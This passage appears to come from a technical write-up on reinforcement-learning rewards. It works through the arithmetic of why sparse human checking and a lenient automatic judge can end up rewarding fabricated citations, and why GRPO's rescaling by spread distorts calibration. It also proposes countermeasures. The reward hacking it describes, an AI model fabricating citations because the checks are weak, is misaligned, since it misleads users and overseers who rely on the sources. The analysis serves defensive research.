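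Human raters can reward a model for fabricating citations if they don't open them. Suppose a rater adds 1 point for a citation they don't open and subtracts 3 if they open one and find that it is fabricated. If they open 10%, about as often as Ding and colleagues' participants checked an answer's citations, a fabricated citation earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. The average becomes negative only when raters open more than a quarter of the citations. An easier solution is to have a program open every link before the rater sees the answer and show the relevant passage beside the claim.

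An automatic judge can also accept wrong answers. The judge that supplied Yin's training reward marked 56.2% of the shuffled model's answers as correct, while the separate raters accepted 5.0%. Developers who rely on such a judge need to compare its scores regularly with those of people who have read the sources, especially for the answers it scores highest.

Even the Brier score can fail if the training method rescales it. With fabricated citations, 28 of every 100 claims about wells are true. Suppose the model's answers to each claim are close to 0.28. GRPO favours the slightly higher answers when the claim is true and the slightly lower ones when it is false. Without rescaling, each claim's pull is proportional to the error, so the total upward pull from the 28 true claims is 28 × 0.72 and the total downward pull from the 72 false ones is 72 × 0.28. Both are about 20, so the model stays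 at 0.28.

But GRPO usually also divides each group's rewards by their spread, which gives every claim equal influence on the model. The 72 claims that lower the model's probability then outweigh the 28 that raise it, and the probability drifts towards 0. The model would end up treating every claim with a fabricated citation as certainly false, which the score was meant to prevent. Subtracting the group's average without dividing by the spread avoids this drift.
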